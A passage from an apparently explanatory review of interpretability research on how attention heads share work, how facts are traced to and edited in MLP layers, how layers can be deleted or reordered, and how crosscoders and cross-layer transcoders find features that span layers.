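This parallels Gordon and colleagues' factory comparison, in which the patches of one cortical area apply a single operation to different kinds of information. In this layer, the operation is fetching something from the recent past, and the heads may apply it to different parts of the vector. The layer's whole group of heads would then correspond to an area, and a single head to a patch. However, neuroscientists know what kind of information some patches handle but not what operation they perform, whereas for these heads the operation is known and the evidence about the information is weak.

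### Other behaviours in the same layer

L1H1 gives about 40% of its attention to tokens other than the previous one. Part of this comes from another key subcomponent, k:119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation marks, brackets and line breaks, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". This subcomponent interacts with q:316, the same query subcomponent that drives previous-token attention, but most strongly at longer distances. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text.

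Nearly every head shows this interaction, but the range varies. L1H4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while L1H0 and L1H5 attend to ones a few tokens back. L1H1 mainly attends more to the current position when that position is a boundary. The researchers suggest that a record of recent boundaries helps the model close brackets or recognise that it is inside a quotation, but they did not trace how later layers use it.

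Head boundaries are therefore misleading here, because L1H1 takes part in at least two behaviours and each of those behaviours also involves other heads. Single subcomponents are imperfect units too, since q:316 serves both behaviours. Removing q:316 should disrupt both, so the experiment that subtracted only its interaction with k:329 is a more specific test of previous-token attention. On this evidence, a pair of subcomponents is the best unit for describing where the heads attend.

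Another behaviour aligns much better with individual heads. Query subcomponent q:308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key subcomponent that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there", so the pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". Both interactions are strongest in L1H3, with a smaller contribution from L1H5 and almost none elsewhere, so a researcher who studied only L1H3 would find most of this behaviour. The detection is crude, because a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

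So even within one layer, some functions are much more widely shared among heads than others. The method allowed every subcomponent to extend over all six heads and still found this difference, which suggests that it does not spread every function across them by default.

### How far to trust the subcomponents

Larger feature dictionaries often split a broad feature into several narrower ones. But when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the parameter decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure given earlier). By contrast, the number of features in transcoders, which imitate MLP blocks, rose roughly in step with the number available. The stable count is a good sign that the method is responding to some structure in the weights. It doesn't prove that the network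 computes with this structure, because a consistent bias would also give a stable count.

An editing experiment offers some further support. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in an MLP block that was important on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its writing direction by hand so that the model predicted an "o", turning emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, although ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. They describe the example as cherry-picked.

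The decomposition is still a rough account of the model. When the researchers kept only the important subcomponents, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Much of what the original learned after that point must depend on subcomponents that the method marks as unimportant.

Removing some combinations of those pieces also damages the network's predictions. The team measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the divergence was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some of this may be harmless. In a network with superposition, every inactive circuit adds a little noise, and an optimiser could keep all the noise that pushes one way and delete the rest, which no realistic edit would do. To limit this problem, the researchers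 made the optimiser use the same settings for a whole batch of texts. They say they do not know how much robustness is enough, but they think their decomposition should have more.

Two assumptions affect the attention results in particular. First, the method uses a rank-one matrix as its standard of simplicity, which the researchers call a proxy that they have no reason to think is the best one. A behaviour that needs many dimensions, such as copying whatever the previous token was, therefore has to be split into many pieces on the copying side, whether or not it works as one thing in the network. The layer uses 226 value subcomponents and 15 query subcomponents. Second, the importance estimates come from another neural network, an eight-layer transformer much wider than the model under study, and errors in them would carry over into the decomposition.

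These are good reasons to doubt the exact list of subcomponents. They matter less for the simpler claim that L1H1 is not the only head in this layer that attends to the previous token, because the other heads' average attention shows this without any decomposition.

### Six heads that summarise the surrounding text

Heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small work together in a different way. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied heads there that spread their attention broadly over the preceding text. Individually, these heads look uninteresting because they do not single out any token.

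Gibson first separates the effect of a token's position from the effect of its content. The share of attention that a head gives to position i is approximately

shareᵢ = posᵢ × contentᵢ / Σⱼ (posⱼ × contentⱼ)

The softmax denominator makes attention hard to analyse, because changing any one token changes the share of attention every other token gets. But if a head attends broadly and depends only weakly on content, the denominator is an average over many tokens and stays fairly steady from one text to another. Gibson measured it on a single "calibration text" and then treated it as a constant.

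Each token then contributes separately to the head's output. In six of the layer's 12 heads, attention declines slowly with distance in a similar way, so Gibson gave these heads the same position weights and added their contributions. The result, which Gibson calls the contextual circuit, is a weighted sum over the surrounding words.

This sum is available to neurons in the next MLP block. Since each vocabulary token's contribution to each neuron can now be calculated from the weights, Gibson could search for neurons that respond to context without running the model on a large body of text. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "colour", "favourite" and "London" push its activation in one direction, and "color", "mom" and "Texas" push it in the other. Many of the neurons found this way had an interpretable pattern, including some that had not been active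 on the calibration text.

The approximations are reasonable for ordinary prose. Separating position from content typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong place, which should matter little to a neuron that adds up evidence from many words. The approximations are worse for computer code, because some of the heads respond to common words such as "the", which appear at an unusual rate in code. Gibson did the main analysis for only one current token, "the", at one position in the text.

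This is a good example of several heads contributing to one function, since the neuron receives only their total. It is weaker evidence that the function needs all six heads, because adding them together before examining a neuron cannot show whether one or two would have been enough. Unlike the heads in the toy models of superposition, these six have similar attention patterns that are easy to describe.

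### Evidence from larger models

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for attention shared between heads in an 18-layer transformer. They trained a substitute for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which could move information using any weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. They trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

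This comparison is useful evidence because it tests the head boundary directly, and finds that features fit worse and are less interpretable when they cannot mix patterns from different heads. The worse fit might only reflect lower flexibility, since features that can mix patterns would probably fit better even if the network did not combine its heads in that way. Flexibility does not explain the drop in interpretability as easily. Jermyn and colleagues describe the comparison as a moderate reason to believe in superposition across heads, and ask readers to treat all their results as preliminary.

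They also found signs of sharing between layers. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the heads of two layers, six apart, needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. The team chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so the result may not be typical.

Some functions are spread over more heads than others. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced attention layers with a large set of simpler learned units and found that about 25% of these units corresponded to several of the original heads. Induction was mostly confined to single heads, though the paper does not establish why. If induction is unusual in this respect, the best-known example of a head with a clear function may have given researchers too favourable an impression of heads in general.

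Jermyn and colleagues' features could already draw on several heads at once, so Goodfire's summary is a little too strong in stating that no earlier method could automatically identify attention computations spanning several heads. But Jermyn and colleagues' method took the model's attention patterns as given and could not explain why the heads attended where they did. Parameter decomposition can trace those patterns back to the weights.

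In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 18-layer model, wrote that they still had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of attention superposition. They are looking for behaviour that makes no sense in any single head and becomes clear only across several heads together. Some heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 jointly work out where to break a line of text, but Luger and colleagues do not count them as an example because each head is understandable alone.

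By that standard, the previous-token behaviour in Bushnaq and colleagues' model would not count either, because L1H1 was recognisable as a previous-token head before anyone decomposed it. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that heads sharing a function is not enough for superposition. They reserve the term for layers that perform more computations than there are heads sharing them. So for larger models, there is direct evidence that heads share work, but only indirect evidence that they hold overlapping behaviours that could not be identified from any single head.

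## Layers as places where facts are stored and steps are done

The heads in one layer work side by side, but layers run one after another, which can lead people to treat each layer as having its own role. Researchers have made two separate claims of this kind. The first is that a model stores a given fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, in the MLP block of a particular layer. The second is that each layer carries out its own step of a computation. Either could be true without the other, and different experiments test them.

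### Tracing a fact to an MLP block

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of which building the sentence is about and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore the original activity at one site, meaning one token position in one layer. The effect of that site is

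effect = P(Seattle, noise with one site restored) − P(Seattle, noise only)

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of MLP blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence, where the model produces the answer.

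Because the residual stream at layer 15 already contains everything that earlier layers have added, the 8.7 points do not show that layer 15 itself supplies the fact. So Meng and colleagues repeated the test while holding the MLP blocks at that token in their noisy state. Restoring a low layer now had little effect, but restoring a higher one worked about as well as before. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference. Recall therefore seems to depend on how the MLP blocks in the middle layers process the subject.

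To test this further, they built an editing method called ROME, which treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a lookup table. The key k is the pattern of neuron activity that the subject produces, averaged over several contexts. The value v is an output vector that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris", and an optimiser searches for it. ROME then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

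where C records which keys commonly occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and the C⁻¹ term keeps the disturbance to other keys small. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, the middle of the network is a meaningful region, but its individual layers are not. People still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select six neighbouring layers in each of its models, and reports that recall in Llama-3.1-8B peaks at layer 4.

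### Editing a fact somewhere else

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. They traced each fact, used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored the result as

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

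where both probabilities are those of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with a stronger trace were slightly *harder* to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although editing methods work well on layers 4 to 9.

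Part of this is probably a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had very little variation left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a noisy input, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

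Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". If so, an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, so the result weakens the case for using a trace to choose a layer more than it weakens their original hypothesis. Tracing had also correctly pointed to MLP blocks and the last token of the subject, which are good places to edit on average.

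How well tracing predicts where edits work can depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so unreliable tracing probably doesn't explain the mismatch in Dream. These figures compare whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing could be a good guide to which layers can be edited in general, yet a poor guide to where a particular fact can be edited.

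The layer to which an individual fact is traced seems to depend on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. The trace for the Space Needle moved from layer 18 to layer 14 when the sentence changed from "is located in downtown" to "You can find". These are only a few examples, but a fact stored in one layer should trace to that layer however it is worded. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more systematic split in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule traced to layers 2 to 4, and particular instances of the rule to layers 13 to 15.

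### Several layers for one fact

Tracing restores one site, or one window of neighbouring layers, at a time. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) instead looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can recall a fact about it. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

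For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. They copied the name's activity at that layer to all later layers and checked that the model still answered "German". Then they worked forward from the embedding, skipping as many layers as possible at each step. The skipped layers received activity from a sentence about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer stayed "German", the model did not need those layers to process Merkel's name.

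The name was ready early, at layer 4.6 on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. A typical fact needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, so a single layer was rarely enough. The title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, since 79% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33% of Llama's. Most of Llama's paths were unbroken runs of early layers.

When the researchers allowed the path to end later, they found a different working path for about four-fifths of the facts in each model, one that was longer and lay deeper in the network. It is unclear whether the models ever use these alternatives in normal operation. Their depth depended on the method. The average end point in Llama moved from layer 14 to layer 18 when the skipped layers received a frozen copy of Merkel's activity instead of activity about Gates.

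Hochman and colleagues think this may explain why tracing and editing disagree, because an edit could succeed at any step the computation needs, wherever the knowledge is stored. That explanation is plausible for edits in the early layers but less convincing for late ones. ROME also succeeded at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and if GPT-J resembles these two models, it has finished processing the subject long before then. It seems more likely that the late edits override the earlier result.

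### What lesions, restorations and edits can show

Causal tracing is roughly a lesion study in reverse. A lesion study tests whether the system can work without one part, while tracing tests whether restoring the activity in one part is enough to recover the answer. An edit tests whether someone can control the answer by changing that part. A layer can pass any one of these tests and fail the others, so conflicting results need not mean that an experiment went wrong.

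A lesion study could miss a layer's importance if the alternative paths compensate for its loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did for the name movers. It could also lead researchers to credit a layer with work done elsewhere. When a patient loses an ability after a stroke, the damaged region may have done the work or only passed a signal to the region that did.

A successful edit may be even weaker evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They picked the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Nudging those heads toward true answers made the model more truthful, while nudging 16 random heads usually did little. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

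But the size and direction of each nudge came from the same activity that had picked out the heads, which gave those heads an advantage. So Wang and Veitch used an optimiser to find the best change at each set of heads. With these changes, the chosen heads did about as well as adjusting the whole model, but random sets of 16 often did just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough alone, though none of the five had looked promising in the original search.

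The experiment tested heads and truthfulness, not MLP blocks and facts, but the same worry applies to ROME, which also uses an optimiser to find its new value. An edit in layer 6 that makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris shows that layer 6 can control the answer. It would show that the fact was stored there only if edits elsewhere failed, and in GPT-J they mostly succeeded.

### Removing and reordering layers

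If each layer performs its own step, removing a layer or running two in the wrong order should ruin the result. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes earlier work in which image-recognition networks with a residual stream survived the deletion of a layer, while those without a residual stream did not. The paper also reports tests that deleted layers from a transformer and found that only the first was crucial.

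In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was equally harmful in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions mostly intact.

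Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, went further and changed many middle layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 and the older model BERT. They did not change the first and last few layers. The table ranks the changes by how much the models' test scores fell.

| Change to the middle layers | Does each layer still run? | Rank (1 = least harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Run side by side, average the results, and repeat three times | Yes | 1 |
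| Run in random order | Yes | 2 |
| Run in reverse order | Yes | 3 |
| Run side by side once and average the results | Yes | 4 |
| Skip | No | 5 |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | Only the centre one | 6 |

Every change that kept all the layers did less harm than skipping them, so the layers must contribute something even when they run outside their usual order. Replacing them with copies of one layer soon reduced scores to chance, so they do not all do the same thing. The middle layers therefore seem to do different work without depending much on their exact order. The exceptions were arithmetic and reasoning, where scores fell most under nearly every change. Scores on mathematical word problems collapsed when the layers ran in parallel.

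Whether two layers count as equivalent depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes copying one layer over another from swapping the two. Copying was often harmless in GPT-2 Medium, where it changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.1 for 98 of the 276 possible pairs of layers. For the first two layers, the divergence was 2.60. In every model tested, swapping did no more harm than copying, and sometimes much less.

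The difference matters to engineers who want to shrink a model by deleting layers. In Qwen3-8B, deleting a layer chosen because its activity resembled its neighbours' raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 9.6%. Deleting one chosen because it could swap places with a neighbour raised it by only 2.5%. Similar activity is a poor guide because neighbouring layers share most of the same running total. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) cites measurements in which the similarity between adjacent layers was above 0.99 but dropped substantially once the shared part was removed.

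Repeating layers can even improve a model's performance. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found that Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions better when a block of its middle layers, around layers 18 to 22 of 36, was run twice. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports similar gains on simple reasoning tasks from repeating four middle layers.

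Westerhoff and colleagues then searched for the best combination of skipped and repeated layers for each of 10,000 mathematics questions. On the easiest level, Qwen3-8B normally answered 48% of the test questions correctly, but some combination gave the right answer for 88%. The second figure is inflated because the search used the right answers and could try many combinations until one worked. In a fairer comparison, which allowed five attempts without access to the answers, five fixed combinations solved 43% of the questions, averaged over six models, while five random samples from the unaltered model solved 37%. A small network trained to choose a combination for each question always chose the normal order.

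The title's comparison with cortical areas is about routing. Westerhoff and colleagues compare layers to cortical areas, and they compare the network that chooses between layers to the thalamus, which passes signals between parts of the cortex. They do not discuss whether the borders of layers or cortical areas are in the right place.

### Why neighbouring layers can trade places

The algebra of the residual stream explains much of this. Suppose the stream holds h, and two successive layers add f and g. In the normal order, the result is

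h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

With the layers swapped, it is

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

The two results differ by

[g(h + f(h)) − g(h)] − [f(h + g(h)) − f(h)]

Each bracket measures how much one layer's output changes because the other ran first. If both layers make small updates to a large total, each receives nearly the same input in either order, so its output changes little. Deleting the first layer removes f(h), and copying f over g removes g's contribution, so both usually do more harm than a swap. The argument fails when g depends heavily on what f has just added.

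It also fails when the updates are large. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one layer at a time at several points in training. In a small 12-layer Pythia model, a layer's update was on average 59% as large as the residual stream by the end of training, and skipping a layer changed the top prediction for 37% of tokens. In OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, skipping a layer did so for only 13%.

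The damage from skipping a layer depends on the size of the missing update and the sensitivity of the remaining layers. Tao and colleagues separated the two in the small Pythia model. Between an early stage of training and the end, skipping a layer became more harmful because the updates grew, even though the later layers became slightly less sensitive to a disturbance of a given size. A layer that looks more important after further training may therefore just be making larger updates. The ranking of layers changed less than the size of their effects, with a typical correlation of 0.68 between the first and last checkpoints across the larger models.

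The first layer is different because later layers depend on it for usable input. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, where attention and the MLP block run in parallel, the first MLP block takes only the current token as input, so its output is the same wherever that token appears.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half change the residual stream much less than those in the first half, apart from the last few. Skipping one of these layers barely affected the predictions for later tokens, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. The paper concludes that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next word and computes little that the model will use again. Most of these results come from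 ten mathematics problems, but *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirmed that models underuse their depth across model sizes, kinds of training and tasks. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found the same in protein models, except ESM3, whose weakest layers were mainly the earliest.

### What the order of layers fixes

The order of layers still matters despite these experiments, because information can only move from lower layers to higher ones while a model processes a text. Layer 20 cannot send anything to layer 10, even from an earlier token position, because attention in layer 10 reads every position at that same depth. Information from a higher layer can reach a lower one only when the model produces a token and then reads it as new input. In the cortex, by contrast, feedback connections run directly from higher areas to lower ones.

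A layer's position limits which results it can receive, so a step that needs the result of another must happen later in the network. An induction head, for example, must come after the previous token head whose output it uses. This sets a minimum number of sequential steps, but it does not determine which layers perform them, whether those layers are adjacent, or what else those layers do.

Arithmetic probably suffers from shuffling because its steps depend on one another. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that the depth at which layers mattered did not increase with the difficulty of a mathematics problem or the number of steps in a question. Westerhoff and colleagues found that harder questions were more likely to need a repeated layer in five of their six models. The two results are compatible if models use about the same depth for every question but would sometimes benefit from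 more.

A model can also learn to choose the order of its layers. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained one that picks each next layer from a shared library as it runs. On sudoku and maze puzzles, different orders corresponded to different strategies, and the researchers could make the model use a particular strategy by imposing an order. On ordinary text, the order varied with the language and the script. Information still moves only forward in such a model, but a layer no longer has a fixed place in the sequence.

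### Stages or gradients?

If single layers are poor units, groups of them might be better. Lad and colleagues propose four stages that they believe are common to language models. The early layers join tokens into words and names, and the next group builds features of the text. From about halfway, the model turns those features into candidate next words, and the last layers sharpen the choice.

Several measurements fit this account. Attention is most local in the early layers, as expected if these layers assemble words from neighbouring tokens. When researchers convert the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the predictions get little closer to the final answer until the middle of the network. Neurons that raise the scores of particular words become common at about the same point. They are most numerous about 85% of the way through, after which neurons that lower scores outnumber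 them.

Others divide the network differently. Sun and colleagues describe a beginning, a middle and an end. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) also describes three phases, with borders at one-quarter and three-quarters of the depth. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes behaviour that changes "sharply in depth", whereas Lad and colleagues call the borders between their stages "fuzzy" and say stages can overlap. In models that process tables of data, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found overlapping stages at different depths from those in language models.

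This resembles the disagreement between maps of the cortex. Glasser and colleagues looked there for steep changes in at least two independent measures. Layer 6 of Qwen3-8B nearly meets that standard. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the predictions readable from the residual stream change abruptly at this layer, and that skipping or repeating a block of layers that straddles it destroys the model's accuracy. Csordás and colleagues found that several measures change together near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, including the size of each layer's update and its influence on later tokens. Those measures are not fully independent, because a layer that adds little to the stream also tends to have little influence.

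Apart from a few such places, the changes look more like gradients. Local attention fades and word-promoting neurons accumulate over many layers, and different properties change at different rates. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) describes early, middle and late stages but treats them as "coarse-grained" summaries, because the parts within each layer change less evenly than the layer's average. Gradients and borders can coexist, as they do in the cortex, where distinct areas lie along a broad axis from sensory to association cortex. But V1 differs from its neighbours in several ways at once, and in most models only the first layer stands out so clearly.

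Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper, separately trained one. They tried to predict the activity in each layer of the deep model from each layer of the shallow one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model. The deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers, in smaller steps. If so, a layer number is mostly a position in a gradual process, and the number of layers the engineers chose determines how finely that process is divided.

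## Learned features that span layers, and whether they are better units

If layers are steps in a gradual process, a feature can span several of them. For example, the information that a text is about Copenhagen might enter the residual stream in an early layer and stay there until the end. Researchers who analyse each layer separately will then find one Copenhagen feature in layer 2, another in layer 3 and so on, and may mistake them for separate parts of a mechanism. To avoid this, some now train feature dictionaries that each cover many layers.

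### How a feature comes to have no single layer

The simplest reason a feature spans layers is that an MLP block's output persists in the residual stream. But in many models the stream's norm grows exponentially with depth, and every component rescales the stream before reading it, so an early contribution becomes a shrinking share of what later components receive. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model must therefore keep amplifying any information that later layers use. The same feature then appears in the output of many MLP blocks.

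Several layers can also build a feature together. If what one layer adds hardly affects the next, the two act like halves of one wide layer, and each can compute part of the same feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call this cross-layer superposition and think it natural when a model has more layers than its computation has steps. It would also help explain why swapping neighbouring middle layers does so little harm.

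Lindsey and colleagues use an imaginary circuit to show how this complicates an analysis. Two features are present in five successive layers. The MLP blocks in the third and fourth of those layers combine them into a new feature, which is still present in the fifth. An analyst with a separate dictionary for each layer finds the two original features five times each and the new one three times, for a total of 13. Most of the arrows between these 13 features show only that a feature in one layer causes itself in the next. An ideal description would have three features and two arrows.

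### One dictionary for many layers

Lindsey and colleagues' remedy was the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads from many layers and rebuilds all of them from one list of features:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)

âₗ = Dₗf + bₗ

Here aₗ is the activity in layer l, and âₗ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. The matrices Eₗ and Dₗ read from and write to that layer, b and bₗ are constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list f has no layer number, so at any token a feature has a single strength for the whole stack. But it has a separate direction in each layer, which I can call dᵢₗ for feature i. Training minimises

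squared error in all layers + Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖

where the second term keeps the number of active features small.

This method counts activity in two layers as the same feature if it occurs on the same inputs, even if it points in different directions. Yun and colleagues had earlier required the direction to stay the same. The choice matters because Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, although much less than chance would predict. The layers therefore do more than pass the features along unchanged.

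Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder did substantially better on the training objective, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. At large compute budgets, however, it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same score. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and many extended over most of the model. The researchers also limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The score changed fairly steadily as they widened the window from one layer to all 18, so no particular width stood out as the natural span of a feature.

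A gradual rise in a feature's strength over several layers is only weak evidence that those layers compute it together. Lindsey and colleagues note that one layer might produce the feature and the next might only amplify it.

The crosscoder's weights can also exaggerate how many layers a feature depends on. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers, deleted one layer at a time from the input, and measured the relative change Sₗ in each feature's activity. They then calculated

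score = Σₗ Sₗ / maxₗ Sₗ

which is 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. In Pythia-410M the average was about 2. A similar score based on the sizes of the weights averaged more than 7.

The score describes how the crosscoder reads the network, which may differ from how the network stores the feature. If all eight layers carry the same information, a crosscoder can rebuild all of them after reading from one or two, so the score doesn't mean that the network represents each feature in only two layers.

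Demou and colleagues changed the design by tying the weights for different layers together and by hiding layers at random during training so that no feature could rely on just one layer. Together, the changes roughly doubled the average score. In Gemma 2 2B, they also increased the number of features that a language model judged to represent a meaningful concept from 405 to 3,319 out of 16,384.

The team's other results are evidence against the idea that features are better when they depend on more layers. Tying the weights without hiding any layers left the score near 2, yet this version's features worked best for classifying texts. In Pythia-410M their average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 74.3, compared with 68.1 when the researchers also hid layers and 47.4 for an ordinary crosscoder. Each figure comes from a single training run.

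### Replacing the MLP blocks

A crosscoder describes what a model represents, but a circuit also needs an account of how one feature produces another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the outputs of the MLP blocks:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖ→ₗ aₖ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ lists the strengths of the features that start there, and ŷₗ approximates that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. So a single Copenhagen feature in layer 1 can account for all the later layers that amplify it.

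The team trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, 88 features were active per token in the research model and 235 in Haiku, with normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7% respectively.

When the researchers replaced all the small model's MLP blocks with the transcoder, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text. But the replacement is a poor substitute for the original on these prompts.

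To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as a constant and hold the attention patterns fixed. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Up to its threshold, each feature's activity is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, and a contribution from feature s to feature t is simply

activity of s × weight from s to t

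The researchers draw the contributions as a graph and remove the parts that matter little to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### A shorter route from Copenhagen to Denmark

One of their prompts is the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The team traced it once with a separate transcoder for each layer and once with a cross-layer transcoder. The separate transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced that chain with features in layer 1. The average path from the input to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

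The shorter graph is easier to read and less fragile. If a dictionary lacks one of the seven Copenhagen features, the researcher can't trace the path past that point, whereas a single feature that spans the layers leaves no such gap.

But in the separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, their shorter circuit misrepresents it. Merging copies of one feature is harmless, but the method may also have removed real steps in the computation.

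### When the shortcut skips a step

Suppose a network must answer yes only when exactly one of A and B is true and exactly one of C and D is true. Suppose also that it checks each pair in its first layer and combines the results in its second. Only four of the 16 possible inputs produce a yes, so a cross-layer transcoder could have one first-layer feature for each of those four, which writes "yes" directly into the second layer's output. The transcoder would get every answer right, but its circuit would show a lookup table instead of the network's two steps.

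*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of rewriting in a Boolean toy model whose true circuit was known. It also argues that common sparsity penalties encourage the rewriting. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use shows why. For each feature, it is proportional to

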